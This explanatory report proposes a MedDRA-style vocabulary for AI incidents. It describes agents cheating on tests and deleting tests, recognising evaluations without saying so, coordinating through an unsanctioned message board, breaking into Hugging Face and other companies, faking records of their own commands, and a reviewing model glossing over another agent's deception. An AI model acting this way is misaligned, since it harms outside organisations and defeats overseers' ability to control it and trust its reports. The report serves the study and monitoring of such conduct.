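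Databases of reports on marketed drugs have no end date, so their owners have to upgrade to new MedDRA versions. Veeva, which sells software for such databases, explains that activating a new version automatically updates the hierarchy shown on stored cases. Users need to recode in bulk only if a term has changed between current and non-current. This is regrouping by LLT, and it handles moved terms well. But if the MSSO adds a more exact term and leaves the general one current, the software probably won't flag the old reports, because their term's status hasn't changed. In the invented example, the 30 general reports a year would keep the general term.

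Other software checks more closely but still relies on the old term's status. *Clinical Coding module*, a manual for a trial database, describes a tool that finds every response coded in an earlier version of MedDRA. The tool's options depend on whether the LLT is still in the dictionary and current. The database logs each changed code, so a later analyst can see what the coder originally chose.

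Automatic recoding can also discard detail. According to Oracle's *Enhanced MedDRA Recode to handle non-current LLT (Enhancement 28219520)*, when a company recodes with the Japanese edition of MedDRA and chooses to process non-current terms, the tool replaces a non-current English LLT with the code of its PT. The PT count stays correct, but if the MSSO later splits that PT, the analyst can't use the original LLT to sort the old reports unless someone kept a copy.

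Old codes can affect new reports too. Many companies use software that stores each verbatim with the term a coder chose for it and reuses that term when the verbatim comes up again. The good-practice chapter tells companies to update these lists when they install a new version. Otherwise the software may keep choosing the general term long after an exact one becomes available, and the new term's count will start too low.

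Saved searches are another source of false changes. Version 19.0 introduced an SMQ for medication errors with 123 PTs. The blog epharmacovigilance notes that companies could keep their own search or switch to the SMQ, but that the SMQ might find more reports than the search used for the previous periodic safety report. A company that switched would need to explain any increase.

Organizations that exchange reports also have to agree on when to upgrade. The Danish Medicines Agency updated its guidance in March 2026 but still leaves the date to them. Each year, a company that adopts every release as soon as it appears uses one version through February, a second through August and a third through December. Even a single year's count in its database therefore mixes versions.

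### How much an upgrade changes

No published study seems to measure how many counts or drug safety signals change when a database moves to a new version of MedDRA, but ICH's figures for version 25.1 suggest how many terms a simple release affects. The file of changed lowest level term (LLT) records has 677 entries, and the number of LLTs rose by 577. This leaves about 100 entries for existing LLTs, or roughly 0.1% of the 85,091 in the previous version.

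The share of reports affected could be much larger or smaller than the share of terms changed, because a few common terms account for many reports and thousands of others are rare. ICH's net change per class ranges from 5 terms in *Social circumstances* to 162 in *Investigations*. These net figures can understate the changes, since a class that gained 50 terms and lost 50 would show a net change of zero.

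Disagreement between coders probably affects more reports than a typical release does. Schroll and colleagues found only one study of such disagreement, in which two coders chose different PTs for 12% of events. They explain that widespread uncertainty like this tends to make the link between a drug and an event look weaker than it is. A version change, however, moves all the affected reports in the same direction at about the same time, so it is easier to mistake for a real trend.

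Researchers who use the FDA's public data usually apply one MedDRA version to all years. *An Updated Comprehensive Pharmacovigilance Study of Drug-Induced Breast Cancer* updated PT names and classes to version 27.0 before its analysis. *A real-world pharmacovigilance study of FDA adverse event reporting system (FAERS) events*, on the drug etrasimod, used the same version to keep its classification consistent. Neither reports checking whether this choice changed its results.

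Applying one version to all reports corrects outdated names and moved PTs. It can't separate reports that coders once filed under the same PT, because the FDA's database describes events by PT rather than LLT. If the MSSO promoted *Bruising of face* to a PT, a researcher using this database could not find the earlier cases among the other reports of *Contusion*. Researchers who rely on the database can therefore compare counts across versions only if every old PT, not just every old LLT, falls wholly inside one new PT.

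A split can also create a false signal. The etrasimod study, like many others, uses the proportional reporting ratio, which divides an event's share of one drug's reports by its share of the reports for other drugs. Suppose an event makes up 1% of reports for every drug, but MedDRA has had a PT for it for only one year. The older drugs have 10,000 reports from ten years, and only the 10 cases from the last year have the new PT, a share of 0.1%. A drug launched a year ago has 1,000 reports, and all 10 of its cases have the new PT, a share of 1%. The ratio is 10, which looks like a strong signal, although the new drug is no riskier than the others. Limiting the comparison to reports from the last year would make the ratio 1.

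Comparisons between AI models would be especially prone to this error because developers replace models so often. Reports about a new model would all use the latest terms, while most reports about its predecessors would use older ones. A recently named behavior would then look like a problem of recent models.

### Cimino's requirements

Vocabulary developers still use Cimino's list. SNOMED International's *Medical Vocabularies*, based on its editorial guide from January 2026, explains how SNOMED CT meets each requirement. MedDRA meets several of these requirements. Its codes have no built-in meaning, its terms can belong to several classes, and its levels offer different degrees of detail. Cimino also suggests that a vocabulary with several hierarchies could designate one for purposes that require a single hierarchy, as MedDRA does with the primary SOC.

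MedDRA also does fairly well on gradual change. Cimino asks maintainers to describe clearly what they changed and why. He accepts additions, refinements and the retirement of obsolete terms, but objects to major name changes and the reuse of codes. The MSSO explains its decisions in detail and reuses a code only for some renamed terms.

Permanence is harder. Cimino wants a concept's meaning to stay fixed once it exists, even if its preferred name changes or it goes out of use. MedDRA keeps its old LLTs, but the reports that count toward a PT can change while its name stays the same. If the MSSO promoted *Bruising of face* from an LLT to a PT, the PT *Contusion* would in practice cover every bruise except those on the face, so its meaning would depend on which other terms were in the dictionary.

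Cimino makes the same objection to terms that include "not elsewhere classified" (NEC). Such a term covers whatever the other terms leave out, so its meaning shifts as the vocabulary grows, which he calls "semantic drift". Harrison's examples show this drift in MedDRA's NEC groups. *Wrong device dispensed* was in *Device issues NEC*, *Drug administered to patient of inappropriate age* was in *Product use issues NEC*, and *Drug prescribing error* was in *Medication errors NEC*. All three moved to more specific groups in version 20.0, so the old NEC groups lost reports without any change in what patients experienced. The new arrangement also has an NEC group, which will probably lose terms in the same way.

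A catch-all term is hard to avoid in a vocabulary for new kinds of events, because coders need somewhere to put reports that fit no other term. An AI vocabulary could have one as long as nobody treated its count as a trend. Before each release, coders could review the reports filed under the catch-all, while the verbatims were still available, and recode those that fit a new term.

Cimino also wants software to recognize when two codings mean the same thing. In his example, a physician records a diagnosis as *Pneumonia* with the modifier *Left Lower Lobe*. Years later, the vocabulary adds a single term for the whole diagnosis. If that term has a formal definition linking it to pneumonia and to the left lower lobe, a search for it can also find the old record. MedDRA includes written descriptions of some concepts to help coders, but it has no formal definitions that would let software match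 codings this way.

An AI vocabulary could use Cimino's approach by recording a few basic facts separately from the term. If each report in the invented example had included a field for whether the model performed the step, software could have sorted the 30 general reports without anyone rereading them. But the maintainers would have to choose the fields in advance, and a new behavior might differ from older ones in a way that no field captures.

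## Reward hacking: one AI behavior under several names

A coding agent that has to make a program pass its tests can delete the tests instead of repairing the program. Since 2025, developers, evaluators and journalists have described this kind of conduct as reward hacking, cheating, specification gaming and test exploitation. These names overlap, but people who use them would not always count the same cases.

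### Where the definitions differ

In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic defined reward hacking as finding a way to maximize rewards that "technically satisfies the rules of the task, but violates the intended purpose" (quoted in a forum post by Taucher, 2025). Its examples include hard-coding, in which the model writes a program that only outputs the expected answers, and special-casing, in which the solution passes the tests but is too narrow for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 defines it more briefly as exploiting loopholes that go against the spirit of a task.

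METR (2026), an independent organization that measures what AI models can do, uses the word "cheating". In its tests, a model cheats if it improves its performance by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows.

Suppose that during a METR evaluation, a model deletes tests it was told not to delete. METR would call this cheating because the task disallows it. It is less clearly reward hacking under Anthropic's 2025 definition, because the model broke a rule instead of technically satisfying it. If the model did the same in a customer's project, METR's definition would not apply, because METR wrote it for its own evaluations.

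According to R&D World, OpenAI acknowledged "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results" in its GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra contains none of the four names. It discusses authorized scope, circumvention of controls and sandbagging (strategically underperforming in an evaluation).

Two other OpenAI terms depend on what the model was reasoning about. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines verbalized metagaming as reasoning, in the text a model produces before it answers, about how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. Oversight gaming is the special case in which the model acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the evaluation result is meant to show. If two agents deleted the same test, the deletion could count as oversight gaming only for an agent that had written about the grader.

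On its blog, the software vendor MindStudio uses "specification gaming" to describe a model that faithfully pursues a goal someone specified incorrectly or incompletely. The blog is not an authority on the definition, but it shows that the choice of name can also assign blame, since "specification gaming" suggests a fault in the instructions while "cheating" suggests a fault in the model.

People can also disagree about whether there was a fault at all. In a customer service test, Claude Opus 4.5 had to follow an airline's policy against changing certain bookings, and it found an indirect way to make the change. The benchmark scored this as a failure, but Anthropic, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, praised it as creative problem solving, while conceding that in other contexts such conduct "could count as reward hacking". The behavior stopped when the policy explicitly ruled out every path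 to a change. To code such a case, a coder needs both the policy's wording and an account of what the model did.

### Version 1.0 of an illustrative vocabulary

Most of this wording fits under one PT, *Reward hacking*. In this illustration, which no organization has adopted, the PT means that a model meets a task's measure of success, or tries to, in a way that defeats the task's purpose or breaks its rules. It covers ordinary use as well as tests, and coders can apply it without knowing what the model was reasoning about.

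The PT belongs to the HLT *Invalid routes to a passing result*, the HLGT *Problems while carrying out a task* and the SOC *Effects on assigned work and tests*. These groups describe the stage of the task and what the behavior affected.

The table lists the LLTs and the wording each is based on. The last column shows where each LLT would go if the maintainers later split the PT.

| LLT in version 1.0 | Origin of the wording | PT in version 2.0 |
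|---|---|---|
| *Reward hacking* | Anthropic, Opus 5 card | Unclear |
| *Cheating on a task* | OpenAI, quoted by R&D World | Unclear |
| *Specification gaming* | MindStudio | Unclear |
| *Hard-coded expected output* | Anthropic, quoted by Taucher | *Result fitted to a test* |
| *Special-casing to pass tests* | Anthropic, quoted by Taucher | *Result fitted to a test* |
| *Inferred grading criteria satisfied instead of task* | Anthropic, Opus 5 card | *Result fitted to a test* |
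| *Tests edited or deleted to pass* | Anthropic, Opus 5 card | *Interference with a test* |
| *Hidden tests revealed through submissions* | METR | *Interference with a test* |
| *Expected answer extracted from hidden source code* | METR | *Interference with a test* |

Version 1.0 leaves out some related terms. Verbalized metagaming describes reasoning rather than behavior, so it would fit better in a separate class for findings about a model, much as MedDRA keeps test results in *Investigations*. Oversight gaming could include deliberately scoring low, which is the opposite of what the preferred term describes.

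Some reports need two terms. In one evaluation, Claude Opus 5 calculated a company's net working capital as 3,300, which was not one of the answer choices. According to Anthropic, it tried to guess the answer key and chose an option of about 3,600. It also left out a figure that would have exposed the mismatch and presented its choice as the result of the calculation. A coder could use *Inferred grading criteria satisfied instead of task* for the choice and another term for the misleading explanation.

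A search for the word "hack" would also find cases that don't belong under the PT. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic screened 850 transcripts of Opus 5 and its earlier versions on tests of dangerous capabilities. An automated grader flagged 18 as at least slightly concerning. In 16 of these, the model had found a way to score more points but declined to use it because it regarded doing so as "gaming" the test, as a "hack", or as meaningless given the purpose of the task. None of these 16 cases meets the PT's definition.

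### Splitting the term

Splitting the PT would be practical because the two behaviors need different fixes. If models change tests or obtain hidden answers, developers need to isolate the tests better. Tests need to be harder to pass without doing the work if models leave them alone but submit work that merely passes. *Interference with a test* could also have a secondary link to a class for security problems, which would make no sense for hard-coded answers.

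Six of the nine LLTs fall wholly inside one of the new PTs, so software could reassign the reports coded to them. METR's examples from GPT-5.6 Sol are both clearly interference. In one task the model packaged exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

OpenAI's sentence about "cheating on tasks" is too vague to assign to a specific term, and so is a published rate of reward hacking with no breakdown by method. Only someone with the transcripts could sort the cases behind either one by method. Without the transcripts, counts for earlier years would have to be ranges.

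Anthropic also lists cases in which Opus 5 worked around a restriction to reach "a tool, credentials, or information it was not meant to have". If the information was a test's answer, the case is interference. If the model needed the tool to finish a user's task, the earlier hypothetical term *Action beyond authorization* fits better. The one-line description is not detailed enough to tell which happened.

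The split would also give some reports two terms instead of one. For example, a model might extract the expected answer and then write a program that outputs it. In version 1.0 both acts fall under *Reward hacking*, but in version 2.0 each has its own PT. Adding the counts of the new PTs would therefore give a higher total for the same reports. Counting distinct reports under the HLT would avoid this.

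### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, and the result depended almost entirely on how it classified cheating. The 50% time horizon is the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR gives the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Task length is the time a person would need, and eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out that the time horizon doesn't measure how long the model can run.

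METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

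The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of them robust measurements, and 270 hours is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks.

An invented example with ten runs at each task length shows why the classification has such a large effect.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating attempts | Success rate if cheating fails | Success rate without cheating runs | Success rate if cheating succeeds |
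|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 1 | 0 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 4 hours | 7 | 2 | 1 | 70% | 78% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 2 | 2 | 6 | 20% | 50% | 80% |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops to 50% somewhere between 4 and 16 hours. If cheating runs are excluded, it reaches 50% at 16 hours, but this result is based on only four runs. If cheating counts as success, the rate is still 80% for the longest tasks, so the time horizon is longer than any task in the test and the analyst has to extrapolate. METR had a similar problem when it discarded Sol's cheating attempts, which left it with no data for several informative long tasks. This helps explain the very wide confidence interval.

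Even with a shared term for reward hacking, evaluators would have to decide how to score the runs where it occurs. A model that steals an answer might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the run as a failure can understate the model's ability, while counting it as a success can overstate it. Discarding such runs can also bias the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it finds hard. If evaluators published a code for every run along with the length of the task, readers could calculate the result under each method and see how much it depends on borderline cases.

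METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, that Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### The same name in different tests

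Even if everyone agreed on what reward hacking is, rates from different tests would not be comparable. Anthropic has tested several models on coding tasks that are impossible to complete honestly, with and without an instruction not to hack. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of its card for Claude Mythos Preview, and All Things How, a technology site that covers the Opus 4.7 card, give these rates:

| Model | Coding, no anti-hack prompt | Coding, anti-hack prompt | Computer use, neutral prompt | Computer use, anti-hack prompt |
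|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% | 24.0% | 31.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | – | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 3.8% |

The prompt can change which model looks better. On coding tasks, Mythos Preview hacked less often than Opus 4.7 without the anti-hack prompt but more often with it. With the anti-hack prompt, Opus 4.6 hacked less often in coding but more often in tasks that involved operating a graphical interface. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat.

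The alignment assessment in the Opus 5 card gives no hack rate for impossible tasks. For that assessment, Anthropic looked for reward hacking by having other Claude models summarize about 1.5 million episodes from the final phase of training, and it lists the findings mostly without rates. The Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 cards both use the term "reward hacking", but readers can't use these findings to extend the earlier series of rates.

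A change in a test from one card to the next can also look like a change in the models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, measures how well a model can tell real usage data from synthetic copies when asked. In the Opus 5 card, the institute reports 95% accuracy for Opus 5 and 88% for Mythos 5. It had switched to prompts that brought out this ability better, which raised every model's score. These two figures are comparable because the institute also retested the older models. A reader who compared the 95% with an earlier figure for Mythos 5 would attribute some of the effect of the new prompts to the new model.

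Anthropic added two dimensions to its audit in the Opus 5 card, including approval-gate bypass, in which a model takes an action that needs human approval without getting it. Anthropic also scored older models on the new dimensions, which serves the same purpose as recoding old reports but only works while those models are still available to test.

Published rates can also be wrong. In September 2025 Anthropic corrected the Claude 4 card's figures for the Claude Code Impossible Tasks test, about a month after it published the right numbers in another document. Anyone who had copied the original figures into a comparison would have had to notice the correction to fix it.

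With a shared term, readers would know that two developers were looking for the same kind of conduct, and individual incidents would be easier to group and count. The developers' tasks, prompts and graders could still differ, so a report of a hack rate would need separate fields for the test and its version, the prompt, the grader and the number of runs. Medical coding works similarly, since the term *Blood glucose increased* doesn't include the value or the unit, which are recorded separately.

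### When the model recognizes a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Evaluators often count how often a model mentions that it might be in a test. Opus 5 mentioned this 9.8% of the time in one of the UK institute's evaluations and 2.8% in another. The institute attributes the low rates mainly to its new methods for making tests realistic. Anthropic found fewer such remarks from Opus 5 than from Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5 in its own audit, but does not know why.

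Models can recognize tests without mentioning it. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.6 could often distinguish evaluations from real use "even when this awareness is not verbalized". For Opus 5, Anthropic used software that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. In one task, an earlier version of the model was asked to audit expenses, with no mention of grading in its instructions. It noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice and wrote in its reasoning that it would note the overlap. The decoded descriptions included "maybe the grader is lenient". The model's final report counted the receipt twice and didn't mention the overlap.

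A coder who saw only the report would record an arithmetic error. A coder who also had the decoded descriptions might choose *Inferred grading criteria satisfied instead of task*, although such descriptions are interpretations of the model's activity, not records of its intentions. Developers with better tools for looking inside their models could therefore have higher counts of reward hacking for the same conduct.

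Very low rates can also mislead. Transformer reports that Astra scored 0.0% on a test designed to tempt it into cheating on hard problems. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested as a limitation of its alignment results. It also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which makes misconduct harder to detect. After testing Sol, METR said it may become more worried if future models show much less undesirable behavior, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

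### Naming a behavior too early

Standardizing terms now could make it harder to revise concepts that researchers don't yet understand well. Once a term has a code and a yearly count, developers write tests for it and regulators compare its totals. Both then have a reason to keep the term even if it turns out to combine unrelated kinds of conduct. The name *Reward hacking* already implies that the behavior occurs because the model is pursuing a reward, although a model in ordinary use does not receive one.

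OpenAI's metagaming terms show how quickly a concept can change. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and revised both the names and the substance of its metagaming section on 9 September. If the maintainers of an AI vocabulary had adopted *Metagaming* and *Oversight gaming* as separate preferred terms on the day the card came out, then six days later one preferred term would have been a special case of another.

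Under MedDRA's procedures, the maintainers could correct this by demoting *Oversight gaming* to an LLT under *Metagaming*, or by making it non-current if nobody found it useful any more. The slow release calendar would also help, because a term proposed on 3 September would not become official until March, long after OpenAI's revision.

Demoting a term corrects the hierarchy but doesn't change how earlier reports were coded. Someone would have to reread those reports to see whether they meet OpenAI's revised definition of oversight gaming. Demotion also doesn't update totals that others have already quoted.

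It would therefore be safer to promote a new LLT to a PT only after its definition had stayed the same for a release or two. But a new behavior would then have no row of its own in tables of PTs during its first months, when people most want to know how common it is.

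## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion: a new behavior between releases

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They coordinated through a message board that OpenAI had never meant them to have. Version 1.0 of the illustrative vocabulary has terms for cheating on a test, but none for agents that work together when they are supposed to work alone.

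### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that it did not plan to release could exploit security flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says no model has solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

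On 8 July agents began leaving messages for each other in a shared service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part. Those that did mainly looked for ways to get a passing score on tasks they could not solve. They divided up the work, and one agent gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that could ruin their own task but would give the others useful information.

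About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. They obtained passwords and other credentials, copied private code and data, and gained administrator-level access to some of the company's systems. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined. According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and unethical.

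OpenAI and METR both investigated the attack but explain it differently. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked, since many were already confident their tasks were impossible.

### Coding the attack with version 1.0

*Reward hacking* covers only part of this, so the test also needs two of the earlier hypothetical PTs, *Action beyond authorization* and *False report of task completion*. Suppose version 1.0 contains both PTs and two more SOCs. *Effects on systems and data* is the primary SOC for *Action beyond authorization*. *Effects on oversight* covers behavior that weakens people's ability to monitor or contain a model.

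| Part of the event | Best match in version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Agents tried to get a passing score without solving their tasks | LLT *Cheating on a task*, under the PT *Reward hacking* |
| Agents got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet | PT *Action beyond authorization* |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | PT *Action beyond authorization* |
| Isolated agents exchanged messages, files and assignments | No specific term |
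| Agents falsified the records of their own actions | None |
| The test included tasks that were probably impossible | None |

Looking for answers and studying the scorer are both *Reward hacking* if the aim is to pass without doing the task, so the disagreement about motive doesn't affect the first row.

A coder could file the messages under *Action beyond authorization*, but then a table of PTs would not distinguish a group of agents working together from one agent acting alone. Coders might also disagree about whether the term applies. Agents in an earlier training run had built a similar board in May with credentials OpenAI had given them, without needing to exploit any flaw.

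The falsified records need a term too. METR found that at least 96 agents, about 7% of those whose transcripts it reviewed, had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. All the cases it found were small tests of the technique. *False report of task completion* doesn't fit, because the agents were changing the record of what they did rather than claiming to have finished a task.

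The impossible tasks are a fault in the test, not misbehavior, so they belong in a separate class, as faulty syringes do in MedDRA. The maintainers could add that class only in a complex release.

The maintainers also have to decide what counts as one report. The attack could be one report, 700 (one for each attacker) or 1,200 (one for each participant). If they counted agents, the attack would outweigh everything else reported that year. It is more useful to count incidents and record the number of agents in a separate field.

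### The change request

The request proposes two PTs. Each would also have an LLT of the same name.

| | First proposed PT | Second proposed PT |
|---|---|---|
| Name | *Unsanctioned coordination among agents* | *Falsified activity record* |
| Definition | AI agents exchange messages, data or assignments, or try to, without authorization to work together | An AI agent alters, deletes or fakes the record of its own actions |
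| Other LLTs | *Unauthorized communication between agents*; *Unsanctioned message board*; *Data shared with other agents without authorization*; *Assignment given to another agent without authorization* | *Faked command or output*; *Own transcript edited or deleted* |
| Primary SOC | *Effects on oversight* | *Effects on oversight* |
| Secondary SOC | *Effects on assigned work and tests* | *Effects on assigned work and tests* |

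It also proposes two LLTs under *Action beyond authorization*: *Escape from an isolated environment* and *Unauthorized access to another organization's systems*.

A behavior's primary SOC is the class for what it always affects. If several classes qualify, *Effects on oversight* has priority, followed by *Effects on systems and data*. Coordination always defeats the separation between agents, so its primary SOC is *Effects on oversight*. It affects test results only when agents help each other with the test, so that class is secondary. It isn't linked to *Effects on systems and data*, because a message does no damage by itself and a break-in has its own term.

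The order of priority keeps cases of agents evading oversight together, whether the agents were writing software, doing research or taking a test, just as MedDRA's exception keeps birth defects together.

With the new terms, the Hugging Face report has four PTs. Counting only primary SOCs gives two entries for oversight and one for each of the other classes. Counting every placement gives six entries in total, because the two new PTs also appear under *Effects on assigned work and tests*.

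A weakness of this arrangement is that the escape to the internet counts only under *Effects on systems and data*. It clearly affects oversight too, but an LLT has the same classes as its PT. The maintainers could promote the escape to a PT later if more cases appear.

Coordination need not start as an LLT like OpenAI's metagaming terms, which changed within days of publication. Those terms depend on what a model was reasoning about, while messages between agents leave a record that anyone with access can check. Coordination also happened more than once. OpenAI found it in training runs from May onward, and METR notes that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

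The LLTs would still be important. In one training run, OpenAI found that the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed roughly constant while more serious communication, such as sharing data, rose sharply. That rise would have appeared in a count of the LLT *Data shared with other agents without authorization*, but not in a count of the PT.

The definition of *Falsified activity record* has to be strict. Besides the 7% of agents that had faked commands, METR found that at least 20% had expressed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Under looser criteria, which also covered some other tampering with the scorer, the share of agents rose to about 50%. The proposed definition requires an act, so the count would start from the 7%.

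If the reviewers approve these changes, the result is version 1.1. Because that is a simple release, both new PTs would have to stay under existing HLTs until version 2.0.

### Other cases from 2026

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes three incidents in six of these runs. Each time, the prompt told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the contractor Irregular's test environment was online because the two companies had misunderstood each other.

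- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data. In all four runs it recognized at some point that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Early in the run it had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it was in a simulation.
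- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic gives enough detail to code all three incidents. Each gets the LLT *Unauthorized access to another organization's systems*, and the second also gets the earlier hypothetical LLT *Unauthorized package publication*. Both LLTs are under the PT *Action beyond authorization*, so the second incident still counts once at that level if the table counts reports. *Escape from an isolated environment* doesn't apply because the connection was already open.

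Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A coder doesn't have to decide which they were, because the terms describe what the models did. But each report should have a field for whether the model recognized that the target was real and whether it then stopped, since this is the main difference between the three incidents.

The Gemini incidents are harder to code. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google's model broke into three companies' systems in May, during another of Irregular's tests. It guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. Google says the model stopped when it identified the companies as real. Qazinform instead reports in *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* that it stopped "before completing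 the action".

The term *Unauthorized access to another organization's systems* fits if the model got in, as Sabin reports it did. But both accounts omit the exact version of Gemini and the data it reached, so nobody could use either account to compare versions or judge how serious the access was.

According to Qazinform, Google said it did not have to disclose the incidents because they were not misalignment, since Gemini's safety mechanisms had stopped the model. Anthropic's research model also stopped on its own, and Anthropic disclosed that case. A count of disclosed "misalignment" would therefore depend partly on how each company defines the word. Even with a shared vocabulary, developers could still withhold an incident, but they would have less reason to withhold it if the rules required a report for any unauthorized access.

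The Medicare case can be only partly coded. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent got around the controls on a statistics portal, and that no patient records were found. This supports the same LLT as the other break-ins. To decide whether *Reward hacking* also applies, a coder would need to know the agent's task and how success was measured.

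Together with the Hugging Face attack, these cases make eight reports. *Action beyond authorization* applies to all eight in both versions, and version 1.1 also yields one report of coordination and one of falsified records. The new terms don't cause a false decline in the *Action beyond authorization* count because the Hugging Face report also keeps its old PT. But if agents had only exchanged messages, a coder might have used *Action beyond authorization* in version 1.0 and would use only the new PT in version 1.1, so the older reports would need recoding.

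The number of reports depends on the counting rule in these cases too. A single entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), covers breaches by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models. Anthropic alone counted three incidents, and would have counted six if it had counted runs.

Version 1.1 would still lack precise terms for some incidents. ComplexDiscovery reports that the UK AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test where it had deliberately allowed internet access. In the most serious episode, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence real people who maintain open-source software. No model escaped its environment, so *Escape from an isolated environment* would be wrong. *Action beyond authorization* fits, but it omits the model's attempt to deceive people outside the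 test.

Two cases from late 2026 raise the question of who was responsible. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident* describes a breach that the blockchain analytics company Chainalysis disclosed on 30 October. Chainalysis says an outside attacker used "offensive agentic techniques". If the agent did what the attacker wanted, this is misuse by a person and does not belong in a count of AI misbehavior.

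In December, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) reported that the AI company Perplexity had blocked an autonomous agent looking for cloud credentials, and that related attacks had obtained such credentials at two other companies. A person can set a goal and leave an autonomous agent to pursue it, so the maintainers can't code the incident from the word "autonomous" alone. They should keep the report out of the totals until investigators know whether a person set the agent's goal.

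### Recoding from transcripts

Developers who have kept the transcripts can recode old incidents much more reliably than readers of public accounts can. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later search that went far beyond the first 141,006 runs and brought the total to four cases, all in evaluations built by the same partner.

Such searches can be expensive and unreliable. METR spent about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI to analyze about 1,300 transcripts and the messages on the board. Many transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR left much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

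METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. If a developer used its own model to assign codes to incidents, the same tendency could lower its counts of deception. People, or a different company's model, should therefore check a sample of the assigned codes.

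### Half-yearly releases and the pace of incidents

Suppose the AI vocabulary follows MedDRA's calendar, with version 1.0 in March 2026, version 1.1 on 1 September and version 2.0 on 1 March 2027. This is a simplification, because some of version 1.0's wording comes from documents published after March.

| Case | First known event | Disclosure | Delay | Wait until the next release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
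| Coordination among OpenAI's agents | 12 May | 26 August (detailed reports) | 106 days | 6 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July (by OpenAI) | 10 days | 42 days |
| Anthropic's three incidents | April | 30 July | 91 to 120 days | 33 days |
| Gemini incidents | May | 18 September | 110 to 140 days | 164 days |
| Medicare portal | June | September | 2 to 4 months | 5 to 6 months |

Only the first case needs a new PT. OpenAI had mentioned the message boards in a conference talk shortly before the detailed reports, but reviewers who relied on those reports would have had six days before the September release. If they needed more time, coordination would have had no official term until 1 March 2027. That is 187 days after the reports and almost ten months after an agent left the first known note, so most of the delay would have come after disclosure.

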